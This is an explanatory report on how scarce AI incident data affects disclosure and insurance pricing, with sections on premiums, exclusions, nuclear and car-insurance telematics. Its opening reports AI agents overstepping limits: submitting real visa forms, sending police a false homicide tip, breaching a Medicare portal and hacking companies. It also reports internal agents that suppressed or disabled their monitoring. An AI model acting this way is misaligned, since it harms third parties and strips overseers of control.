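In one test, a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

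Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model claimed to have seen someone who matched a description and left the name and contact fields blank. The police therefore had no obvious way to trace the tip to an AI company. The model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic discovered it in late September and the police learned of its origin in early October. They criticised the delay, with some justification, because a false lead in a homicide case can waste time or bring suspicion on an innocent person, and a prompt warning would have let them discard it.

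Anthropic itself reported the visa forms to the government, and IANS reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. The White House responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic's public account still omits some names because some affected organisations asked it to withhold them. Victims can have their own reasons for keeping an incident quiet, and when a developer respects their wishes, outsiders have a less complete record.

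Voluntary disclosure can also be slow or grudging. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach a month before it told the Australian government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

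### Why the total is still unknown

Like the failures in the public databases, these incidents became public only because somebody noticed and reported them. If an agent submits a form to an office that never questions it, and the developer never reviews the transcript, the incident never becomes public. Known cases therefore cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

There is a standard way to estimate an unknown total from incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two lists of incidents are independent, the estimate is:

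total ≈ (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number of incidents on both lists

Suppose OpenAI lists 80 incidents, and victims who don't know about the list report 20, including 10 that are on it. The estimated total is 80 × 20 ÷ 10, or 160, so OpenAI's records would be missing half the incidents.

The figures in the California case cannot be used this way. The 27 public incidents presumably all appear among the 80 that OpenAI acknowledged, so the overlap is 27 and the formula gives 80 × 27 ÷ 27 = 80. The result would be 80 whether OpenAI had overlooked no incidents or a thousand, because both lists come from the same company. Reports from victims would help, but they are not fully independent either. Both the victim and the developer are more likely to notice a conspicuous attack, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

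OpenAI's own count may also be incomplete. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in an earlier review, and developers found others after the Hugging Face breach. A jump in known incidents during the second half of 2026 could therefore mean that agents had become more dangerous, that companies had started looking for them, or both.

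Even with a complete count of incidents, an outsider couldn't calculate a rate without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands in a single set of experiments in early July. The figure for the whole year would also have to come from OpenAI.

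## How does missing incident data change what insurers can offer?

An insurer that lacks incident data can still sell a policy, but it will charge extra for the uncertainty, cap the payout or exclude AI from the cover. All three have happened in the AI market.

### How a premium is built

An insurer starts with the expected loss, then adds its expenses and profit and a charge for the chance that its estimate is wrong or that the year turns out badly:

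premium = expected frequency × expected severity + expenses and profit + charge for uncertainty

The bookkeeping firm's agent had an expected loss of £90,000 a year. If the insurer adds £30,000 for expenses and profit and £30,000 for uncertainty, the premium is £150,000, and the insurer expects to pay out 60 per cent of it in claims. Insurers call this share the loss ratio, and they usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

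An insurer's charge for uncertainty covers both bad luck and ignorance of the true risk, but selling more policies reduces only the uncertainty from luck. Suppose an insurer covers firms that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing £1m in a year. The expected loss is £10,000 per firm. With 100 firms, the standard deviation of the average loss is also about £10,000, so a bad year could ruin the insurer. With 10,000 firms, it falls to about £1,000. Now suppose the insurer doesn't know the true chance, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. The expected loss is still £10,000, but the insurer's estimate will be wrong by £5,000 per firm however many policies it sells. It has to hold capital against that error until it gets better information.

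Most of the inputs to an AI premium are incomplete:

| Input | Usual source | What insurers lack for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Years of claims from similar customers | A long claims record for products that still exist |
| Severity | Claims, court awards, settlements | Costs, which public incident databases rarely record |
| Amount of use | Revenue, payroll, miles driven | Usage logs, which developers and cloud providers hold |
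| Differences between customers | Inspections and application forms | Proof that a firm's safeguards exist and work |
| Losses that hit many customers at once | Catastrophe models | A map of which firms depend on which models |

Severity is probably the easiest gap in the data to fill. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text leads to much the same legal costs as an employee who does so, and that the same applies to data breaches and bad financial advice. Frequency is harder to estimate because an employee's error rate is a poor guide to an agent's.

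The resulting prices can be very high. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for the catastrophic risks of a leading AI developer to cost about 6 to 10 per cent, and doubts that the market would offer much more than $500m of it. A $100m limit would therefore cost $6m to $10m a year, compared with $50,000 to $500,000 for cyber. The two are not directly comparable, because most cyber policies have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Some of the difference therefore reflects greater risk, and nobody outside the insurers can tell how much of the rest they charge because they lack data.

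### When the safe buyers leave

An insurer that knows the average risk may still be unable to sell cover at a price based on that average. Suppose half of the developers looking for insurance expect losses of $1m a year and half expect $5m. Each developer knows its own figure, but the insurer can't tell which developers are which. Ignoring expenses, it charges everyone the average, $3m.

The safe developers would pay up to $1.5m, because they value a predictable bill, but they won't pay $3m. When they leave, the insurer keeps only the risky developers, who cost it $5m each, so it loses $2m on every policy and raises the price to $5m. The risky developers pay that, and the safe ones go without insurance, although each would have paid up to $1.5m for cover that costs $1m to provide. The safe developers would stay at a single price only if at least seven in eight developers were safe, because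 the average loss would then be no more than $1.5m.

A credible signal of risk can bring safe developers back into the market. Suppose an inspection costs $100,000, and every safe developer passes while every risky one fails. The insurer can offer cover for $1m to those that pass, so a safe developer pays $1.1m in total. This can still work if the inspection makes some mistakes. If one risky developer in ten also passes, the average expected loss among those that pass rises to $1.36m, and a safe developer pays $1.46m in total, which is just acceptable. If one in five passes, the average rises to $1.67m and the safe developers leave again. A developer's own assurance that it is careful would be useless as a signal, because a careless developer can say the same thing for free.

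Some evidence suggests that AI companies differ in this way. Trout and colleagues cite research that tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. Although the models were of similar age and ability, the results varied widely, apparently because the safeguards differed. Such differences make adverse selection possible but do not establish that riskier companies buy more insurance. Adverse selection also requires buyers to know their own risk, and developers overlook some of their incidents. If neither side knows the risk, safe developers have less reason to drop coverage, but the insurer still has to charge extra for the uncertainty.

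### Exclusions, cover and silence

Most insurers have neither priced AI risk nor refused it. According to Hinton, RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* examined the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators and found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them and most don't mention them. One company may do all three in different lines of business.

The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wordings. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add its optional clauses excluding bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. ISO's forms appear in more than 80 per cent of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these clauses. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion. It would bar investors'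 claims against an executive for exaggerating the company's AI capabilities, as well as claims for disclosing too little about the company's use of AI.

Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re insures losses from underperforming models, hallucinations, bias and harmful content. AXA XL lets firms that build their own AI applications extend their existing policies to cover poisoned training data and breaches of the EU AI Act. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell standalone policies.

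RAND identified the silent insurers by elimination, so the size of that group is less certain than the existence of the other two. State filings are also an incomplete record of new products, because surplus lines insurers, which usually cover unfamiliar risks first, generally don't have to file their forms. Still, Trout and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the RAND study, also conclude that silent coverage dominates. They cite a March 2026 estimate that it accounts for over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

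Whether insurance would cover the bookkeeper's forty misdirected payments depends on the policy. ISO's exclusions would not apply, because the clients lost money and suffered none of the listed injuries. Berkley's wording would probably exclude the claim. Under a silent professional liability policy, the bookkeeper could reasonably expect the insurer to pay, but might have to argue that an agent's error counts as a professional mistake. According to Hinton, RAND concluded that silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely.

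An AI exclusion may not settle whether a loss is covered, because courts have to decide what counts as AI. ISO's definition includes any trained system that can create content or responses. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reports a warning that such language could exclude any loss in which AI played a part. Since ordinary office software now includes generative AI, a firm might lose cover for the kind of error its staff used to make without it.

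The Washington think tank CSIS sees insurers generally withdrawing from AI cover. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a finding by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Specialist policies pay at most $25m to $50m per customer. The paper calls information asymmetry the most fundamental problem, because insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist.

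A filing permits an insurer to use an AI exclusion, but the insurer may never do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) predicts that adoption will follow soon, though its extent may be unclear at least until policies come up for renewal. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect explicit AI cover to start small and grow as cyber insurance did, which they value at $16.6bn in the US alone. Trout and colleagues give almost the same figure, $16bn, for the whole world, and consider it disappointing because insurance covers only 1 to 10 per cent of cyber losses. Even if AI insurance follows the same path, many losses could remain uninsured for a long time, since CSIS estimates that the cyber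 market took about 20 years to mature.

Even an insurer with perfect incident records might refuse to cover a catastrophic AI incident because the loss would be too large. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that such an incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement.

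### What developers withhold and what insurers fail to record

Insurers themselves are responsible for some of the missing data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Allianz's commercial arm. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but it does not make the top 20 in insurance claims data. Allianz found that many AI losses are claimed under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers against claims over their decisions. Most insurers are not set up to track these losses.

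Claims records can easily miss AI's part in a loss, as one of Allianz's cases shows. An outage hit the supply chain platform of a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work on the platform. Its distribution centres had to switch to paper, and staff picked the wrong products. AI didn't cause the outage, but Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the original failure did. A claims handler could reasonably file this under cyber. The AI developer's logs wouldn't help, since they would show only a gap in the retailer's requests.

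Allianz therefore sorts AI losses by the part AI played. AI may cause harm directly, as when a driver-assist system allegedly missed a vehicle in a truck's blind spot. A loss may also come from how a company governs or describes its AI, as in shareholder suits over exaggerated claims. AI can also increase the scale of a crime such as deepfake fraud, or worsen a loss that began elsewhere, as it did for the retailer. Insurers need to separate these cases because a safer model would do little to prevent the shareholder suit or the retailer's loss.

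Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Mislabelled claims could explain why so few losses have been confirmed, but there are other possible explanations. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes losses as lagging behind a fast-rising risk. If so, many claims have yet to be made. AI may also have caused fewer insured losses than businesses fear. Insurers can't choose between these explanations without going back through their claim files.

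Insurers could collect much of the missing data without developers' help. A claims form could ask whether an AI system caused or worsened the loss, which system it was and who supplied it. Allianz is building a scheme of this kind for all its lines of business. Insurers could also pool their claims data, which US antitrust law allows. Trout and colleagues attribute insurers' reluctance to do so to competition, because an insurer that can price a new risk before its rivals has an advantage.

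Claims forms can't give insurers the information that developers and deployers keep to themselves. The bookkeeper's insurer might record all forty errors and still not know how many near misses came before them, how many payments were correct or whether a model update caused the problem. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes made such gaps worse by helping customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. An insurer defending a customer against a lawsuit may prefer that no clear record exists, even though one would help it set next year's price.

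### Tests in place of a loss history

Trout and colleagues think insurers should not wait for a loss history, because AI products change too quickly for one to be useful. By their figures, the length of task that an agent can complete doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year. Last year's claims therefore come from a very different product than the one being insured now.

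One proposal is to use technical tests in place of the missing incident data. Insurers would estimate how often incidents occur from performance evaluations, which run a system on tasks like those it will face in use. Red-teaming would indicate the worst losses an attacker could cause. Usage data from the developer or cloud provider would replace crude proxies such as company revenue. Insurers would adjust separately for the system's safeguards.

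An insurer could test the bookkeeping agent on 10,000 realistic invoices for which the correct accounts are known. If it misdirects two payments, the estimated error rate is one in 5,000. With so few errors, chance alone leaves a 95 per cent range from about one in 41,000 to one in 1,400. That range is wide, but the insurer could have the result within days and repeat the test after every update. Because the test examines this particular agent, it could also provide the kind of signal that would keep safe buyers in the market.

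The range accounts only for chance, though, and assumes that the test resembles real work. A fraudulent supplier may use a trick that the testers didn't think of. The *International AI Safety Report* found that pre-release tests often fail to predict later behaviour. Insurers would also need to compare test scores with claims to learn which tests predict losses. Old loss data is also a better guide to the size of losses than to their frequency, because the cost of recovering a misdirected payment doesn't change with each new model.

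Insurers that use tests still depend on developers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that how deeply an insurer can test depends on the access an applicant grants, and their plan for measuring use relies on partnerships with developers. An insurer can test the bookkeeper's agent from outside, but the developer could still withhold the agent's change history or the volume of traffic from other customers.

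The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. A market in which tests count for more than a long claims history would suit a young company that has no such history. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the co-authors include employees of established insurers, but some of the evidence deserves caution. For example, the paper notes that the best quarter of cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios more than 20 per cent lower than the market's, and attributes this partly to better selection and monitoring of customers. But it picked out the best quarter by loss ratio, and some insurers would have come out well ahead on that measure through luck alone.

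### The nuclear estimate

Nuclear power offers a better test, because insurers had to price reactor accidents with hardly any accidents to learn from. A 1981 study used the premiums American insurers were charging to estimate the rate of serious incidents, meaning those that damage a reactor's core. To use invented figures, a premium of $400,000 a year for a policy that pays $160m after a serious incident implies about one such incident in 400 years. Trout reports that the study's actual result was also roughly one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

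The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that implied a serious incident about every 200 years, while the insurers' figure implied one about every four years. A 1992 analysis of historical accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

A premium includes more than expected loss, so this method can overstate how often insurers expected an accident. In the bookkeeper's case, where £90,000 of expected loss became a premium of £150,000, it would overstate the frequency by two-thirds. An error of that size could not explain a fiftyfold gap between the two estimates, so the insurers almost certainly considered reactors more dangerous than the government report did. The reactor case is good evidence that insurers can price a rare event sensibly without a long loss history.

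Nuclear insurance is weaker evidence that insurers could cover AI with little incident data. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures the plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges based on the results. It also has a state-sanctioned monopoly and a limit on what it pays, with government support for larger losses. AI insurers have no comparable right to inspect a developer. Reactors also change slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

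After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute through which they inspected one another and shared incident data. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply, so even the insurers' estimate would presumably have become too pessimistic in time.

The nuclear insurers at least knew what kind of accident they were pricing. Trout finds that insurers do fairly well with risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with risks that have not occurred to them. Before 11 September 2001, they commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Incident and near-miss records could help, because testers can learn from them what to look for. Before 2026, an insurer might not have thought to test whether AI agents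 working on separate tasks would set up a shared message board.

### What a careful developer loses

An insurer that cannot tell which developers are careful cannot offer them lower premiums. Suppose a developer with expected losses of $5m a year could reduce them to $1m with safeguards that cost $2m a year. If the insurer can verify the safeguards, the developer saves $4m on its premium by installing them and comes out $2m ahead. If the insurer charges $5m either way, the developer spends $2m and saves nothing on its premium. It may still install the safeguards to protect its reputation, but the insurance gives it no incentive to do so.

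In other fields, insurers have charged safer customers much less. Trout and colleagues report that premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40 per cent depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. In anaesthesia, American malpractice insurers let researchers analyse confidential claims from the 1970s onwards, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment probably explains some of the fall, but the project is still encouraging because the insurers already held the data it needed.

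An insurer can also encourage care when it can't price a risk exactly. Cyber insurers often refuse cover to firms that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The bookkeeper's insurer could require a clerk to confirm every new account number. CSIS argues that exclusions give up this influence. With earlier technologies, insurers eventually offered cover in return for specific precautions, but a company given a blanket AI exclusion doesn't learn what it could do to become insurable.

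Trout supports using insurance to regulate leading AI developers but has several doubts about whether it would work by default. (Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the research predates Trout's job at AIUC.) A liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible, so it can save money by preventing harm or by helping the customer avoid blame. If lawyers cost less than safeguards, the insurer will probably choose lawyers. Better incident data would not change that incentive, and might make insurers more eager to keep the data out of court.

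Competition could also weaken the link between premiums and safety. Insurers entering a new market often sell limited cover at low prices and learn about the risk from later claims, so early premiums may barely reflect safety. Even later, insurers may struggle to compare developers' technical risk, and would then base premiums on easily checked facts such as a company's size and sector. Those premiums could discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but would not reward better safeguards.

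The largest developers may not need outside insurers, because they can use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive may have better access to the parent's incident data than any outsider, but it has little reason to challenge the parent's judgement. If outside insurers exclude catastrophes, their prices won't affect the risks that Trout thinks developers have the weakest ordinary incentives to reduce.

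Trout therefore proposes that governments require a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2bn or more, and forbid them to use captives for this. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each would then have a stake in the others' safety, and the mutual could borrow engineers who understand the systems. But it would still depend on its members to be candid, and they might press it to set premiums too low. To guard against this, Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating from an outside agency.

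## What does car insurance show about exclusive data and forced sharing?

Car insurers have years of experience with exclusive risk data. Many use telematics (devices or apps that record how a customer drives) and normally keep the data from their rivals. Economists have found from real claims that people drive more safely while an insurer monitors them. Economists have also simulated what would happen if insurers had to share what they know, and two of these simulations appear to conflict. In the American one, drivers do worse under compulsory sharing than when the insurer keeps its data and prices to maximise profit. In the Italian one, sharing cuts the average premium by more than a fifth.

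### How the monitoring programme works

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the first major monitoring programme in US car insurance. An unnamed insurer offered the programme only to new customers, who decided whether to take part before seeing the prices for different levels of cover. Those who accepted got a discount on their first six months' premium, however they then drove, and the insurer posted them a small device to plug into the car.

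The device tracks mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and it can beep when drivers do something that counts against them. Drivers have until the end of the fifth month to complete 100 to 150 days of monitoring. The insurer reduces the record to a single score and uses it to set the renewal price. It tells customers the average and range of possible discounts in advance, but not exactly how their driving will affect the price. The average monitored driver gets about 7 per cent off at renewal, and a bad score can bring a surcharge. The adjustment carries over to later renewals, after monitoring has ended.

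Of the drivers who start monitoring, 27 per cent don't finish. Nearly all of them leave during a two-month grace period, when the insurer tells them what discount to expect and they can still withdraw without penalty. Jin and Vasserman count them as unmonitored.

Rival insurers never see the score. Jin and Vasserman confirmed this from the pricing rules that rivals file with state regulators. None of those rules used the score. A driver with a good score could tell a rival about it, but the rival would have trouble verifying it.

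### Safer driving and safer drivers

The insurer gave the researchers records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, starting before the programme began. The researchers matched these with the prices that the insurer's five largest competitors in each state would have charged the same drivers. The analyses that needed competitors' prices used 283,000 drivers in three neighbouring Midwestern states and more than 50 million quotes.

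Monitored drivers made fewer claims, but that alone doesn't establish that the device changed how they drove. Careful drivers may simply be more willing to accept it. Jin and Vasserman separated the two explanations by looking at what happened when monitoring stopped:

effect of monitoring = change in claims after monitoring ends − change in claims among unmonitored drivers over the same period

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect everybody, such as a bad winter. The result was 0.009 claims per driver in six months, or 23 per cent fewer claims during the monitored period than afterwards. The average participant had the device for only 142 days of that period, so a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30 per cent. In later periods, when nobody was monitored, the two groups' claims moved in parallel, which makes it more likely that monitoring caused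 the difference.

The 30 per cent figure applies to drivers who volunteered for monitoring. Those who refused the device may be less able to change their driving, so the figure is probably too high as a forecast for compulsory monitoring. Jin and Vasserman also can't tell whether drivers were responding to the prospect of a discount or to knowing they were being monitored.

People drove more safely while monitored, which explains 64 per cent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to take part, even among people who matched on age, car, accident record and the insurer's other usual measures. After removing the device, drivers who had completed the programme still made 22 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The best-scoring fifth made 60 per cent fewer, while the worst-scoring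 fifth made 40 per cent more.

An insurer would need a very long time to learn this from claims. The average driver in the data makes a liability claim, for harm to someone else, about once in ten years, so most drivers, careful or careless, have no claims on record after six months.

### Why most drivers refuse

Only about 15 per cent of the eligible new customers in the three Midwestern states completed the programme, although in theory a voluntary programme of this kind can end up including almost everyone. In that theory, the safest drivers join first. The insurer concludes that the remaining drivers are riskier than average and raises their price, which persuades the safest of them to join. This repeats until only the worst drivers have not joined.

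Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to expect to gain $93 to accept monitoring. This could reflect concern for privacy, the effort of driving carefully or a misunderstanding of the offer, but their data can't separate these explanations. The figure is lower for older and better-educated drivers. It is also lower for safer drivers, which helps to explain who joins.

The insurer could raise prices for drivers who refused monitoring, but those drivers could then move to a competitor. It left their prices unchanged, mainly because some state regulators objected to any increase. Jin and Vasserman calculate that even an insurer free to set its own prices would charge unmonitored drivers only 2.7 per cent more.

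### Who gained from exclusive data

The researchers estimated the programme's value by simulating the same market without it. The programme was worth $11.60 a year to the average driver, including those who refused monitoring. The insurer's profit rose by $7.90 per driver, or nearly 24 per cent, while its rivals lost $6.20. The total gain was therefore $13.30 per driver, about 1.7 per cent of the annual premium.

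Most of that gain came from drivers having fewer accidents. When Jin and Vasserman removed the improvement in driving from the model, the total gain fell to $4.80. More accurate prices also helped, but much of their effect was to move money from rival insurers to the monitoring insurer and its safest customers.

The calculation assumes that the programme did not change anyone's basic prices. That matches what the monitoring insurer did when it introduced the device. But if monitoring spread and rivals lost many more of their good customers, they might have to raise prices for the rest, including drivers who had refused the device.

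### Making the insurer share its scores

An insurer pays for monitoring at the start and earns the money back at renewal. Suppose a driver appears likely to cost $300 to insure for six months, so every insurer quotes $360. One insurer monitors her and learns that the true figure is $210. It offers to renew her policy for $335, about 7 per cent below the usual price, and she accepts because every other insurer still quotes $360. The insurer makes $125, which is $65 more than the usual margin. The extra $130 from two such renewals would cover the $35 cost of monitoring and leave up to $95 for a sign-up discount.

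If rivals could see her score, one of them could quote $270 and still make the usual $60. The first insurer would have to offer about the same price, so it would lose the extra $65 that funds the sign-up discount.

These figures are invented, but real renewals fit the pattern. Jin and Vasserman found that monitored drivers who received a discount were less sensitive to price than unmonitored drivers, so the insurer could keep some of the benefit of their good scores. Drivers who received a surcharge or no discount were more sensitive to price.

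The researchers then simulated a rule that forced the insurer to give its monitoring data to all its competitors. They compared this with the prices the insurer actually charged and with the prices that would have maximised its profit if it kept the data:

| | Actual prices, exclusive data | Profit-maximising prices, exclusive data | Compulsory sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
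| Strength of renewal adjustments (actual = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Share of all drivers in the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's profit per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Rivals' profit per driver per year | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |
| Change in consumer welfare from actual prices | – | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
| Change in total gain from actual prices | – | +$8.40 | +$2.90 |

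Under the rule, rivals use the scores to win over safe drivers. They adjust prices to the scores 81 per cent more strongly than the monitoring insurer actually did. To keep those drivers, the insurer has to make its renewal discounts 43 per cent more generous than it would if the data were exclusive and it priced for maximum profit. It then earns less from each score, so it cuts the sign-up discount from 22.1 to 8.3 per cent. It also cuts the surcharge on unmonitored drivers, to either 1.6 or 0.8 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Fewer people accept the device, and the monitored share of the market falls by nearly a quarter. Drivers gain from cheaper renewals but lose more from the fall in monitoring, so they end up $2.50 a year worse off on average.

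That loss is measured against prices the insurer never charged. Under compulsory sharing, the average driver is $2.20 better off than under the insurer's actual prices, and slightly more people are monitored. This improvement can't be attributed to the rule, because the simulation also removes the regulatory and managerial constraints that had shaped the insurer's prices. Jin and Vasserman didn't simulate compulsory sharing with those constraints in place, so a regulator can't use their results to determine whether sharing would have helped or harmed drivers in the market as it was.

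A loss of $2.50 is also small, at about 0.3 per cent of the average annual premium. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary for general readers from the US research organisation that published the paper, describes the incentive to invest as "severely reduced". That fairly describes the fall in the sign-up discount, but the number of monitored drivers falls much less. The same summary puts the total gain from monitoring at about $21 per driver with exclusive data and profit-maximising prices, compared with about $13 at actual prices. Adding up the figures in the same way gives about $16 under compulsory sharing, so the programme would still be worthwhile.

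The comparison also depends on how rivals are assumed to behave. In the simulation, rivals' prices stay fixed when data is exclusive but respond to the scores when sharing is compulsory. Rivals receive complete and credible data, and none starts its own monitoring programme. Jin and Vasserman argue that neither restriction changes the broad result. That may be right for a programme covering 3 or 4 per cent of drivers, but is less certain for one covering half the market.

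In the paper's current abstract, Jin and Vasserman call the rule a "data portability policy" and report a result in the same direction. Portability usually means that customers can take their data to another company if they ask, whereas the simulated rule gives every score to every rival. The difference could matter because many drivers don't shop around. The researchers estimate that the average driver gives up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer. Many drivers who pass up that saving probably wouldn't ask for their driving data either, and the insurer would then lose less than in the simulation.

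As an alternative, Jin and Vasserman suggest something like a patent. The insurer would have exclusive use of the data for a short time to recover its costs, and would then have to share it. They don't estimate how long this period should last.

### Competition after telematics arrived

In *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, Reimers and Shiller (2018) looked for harm to competition in the real market. US insurers introduced monitoring programmes in different states at different times, so Reimers and Shiller compared changes in states where a programme had started with changes in states where none had. Insurers might have chosen states where accidents were already falling, so the pair also used differences in state insurance regulations to predict when programmes would arrive. They found a meaningful effect on fatal accidents and no evidence of antitrust concerns.

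The result on competition is reassuring, but it comes from a time when few people used these programmes. Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitoring made up less than 4 per cent of the market in 2014. Programmes that small could hardly have given any insurer much power over prices, even if exclusive data would be a serious problem on a larger scale.

Low take-up also makes the effect on fatal accidents harder to explain. If 4 per cent of drivers accepted monitoring and each then had 30 per cent fewer accidents, the total would fall by only about 1.2 per cent. Monitoring may reduce fatal crashes more than ordinary claims, since the devices discourage speeding and night driving, but the reduction would have to be much larger to show clearly in state accident figures.

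The programmes' start dates are also disputed. In a 2019 article, Reimers and Shiller inferred them from public filings. Jin and Vasserman report that this dated the programme of the insurer they studied up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer had been running trials. If the earlier working paper used similar dates, some of its "after" period contained almost no monitoring. Such errors would usually hide an effect on competition rather than create one, which is another reason to be cautious about the failure to find one.

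### Pooling what Italian insurers already know

Italy shows what happens when many insurers hold different information about the same drivers. Liability insurance is compulsory, and insurers can't refuse a customer. About 50 companies compete in the market, where 31 million contracts were written in 2018. They all see a driver's official risk class, which improves with each accident-free year. But about 80 per cent of policyholders are already in the best of the 18 classes, so an insurer needs its own information to tell those drivers apart.

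*Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of contracts from all Italian insurers between 2013 and 2021, collected by the national insurance supervisor. The data follow drivers who change companies, so the researchers could estimate a driver's risk from several years of claims and see how closely each insurer's prices reflected it. The main estimates use 124,428 contracts with new customers in the province of Rome. They cover the ten largest insurers separately and group the smaller ones together as an eleventh.

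The insurers charged very different amounts for past accidents. One accident in the previous five years added €74 to the premium at one company and €181 at another. An insurer whose prices rise little with risk may still be well informed, because a company that handles claims cheaply may want to attract risky drivers. The researchers therefore built a model that separates how precisely each insurer assesses risk from its costs and its appeal to customers. The data contain only the prices people accepted, so the researchers also had to infer the offers that drivers had turned down.

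They found that insurers with less precise estimates tended to attract riskier drivers but have lower costs per contract. Some companies had apparently become good at picking safe customers, and others at serving customers cheaply.

Cosconati and colleagues then simulated a risk bureau. Every insurer sends the bureau its estimate of what a driver will cost. The bureau combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and sends the same result to everybody. For example, suppose that one insurer expects a driver to cost €300 and another expects €500, but the first insurer's typical error is half as large. The usual method gives its estimate four times the weight:

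combined estimate = (4 × €300 + 1 × €500) ÷ 5 = €340

The calculation also includes how common each level of risk is. Under this arrangement, insurers share their conclusions about a driver, so even a company with poor analysts can use them.

They compared the bureau with two other cases. In one, every insurer knows each driver's true risk. In the other, privacy rules limit all insurers to basic information, so they all estimate risk as imprecisely as the worst-informed insurer does now.

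| | Current market (simulated) | Risk bureau | True risk known | Basic data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | €461 | €362 | €343 | €442 |
| Change in consumer surplus, average driver | – | +€85 | +€92 | +€19 |
| Change for low-risk drivers | – | +€374 | +€631 | −€3 |
| Change for high-risk drivers | – | −€203 | −€447 | +€42 |
| Average cost of insuring a driver | €882 | €870 | €850 | €884 |

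With the bureau, the average premium falls by 21.6 per cent. Consumer surplus, a measure of how well off drivers are after paying, rises by 15.7 per cent. The change in consumer surplus is easier to interpret in euros, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point. The researchers set customers' liking for one insurer to zero, and a different choice would have changed the percentage without changing anyone's gain or loss.

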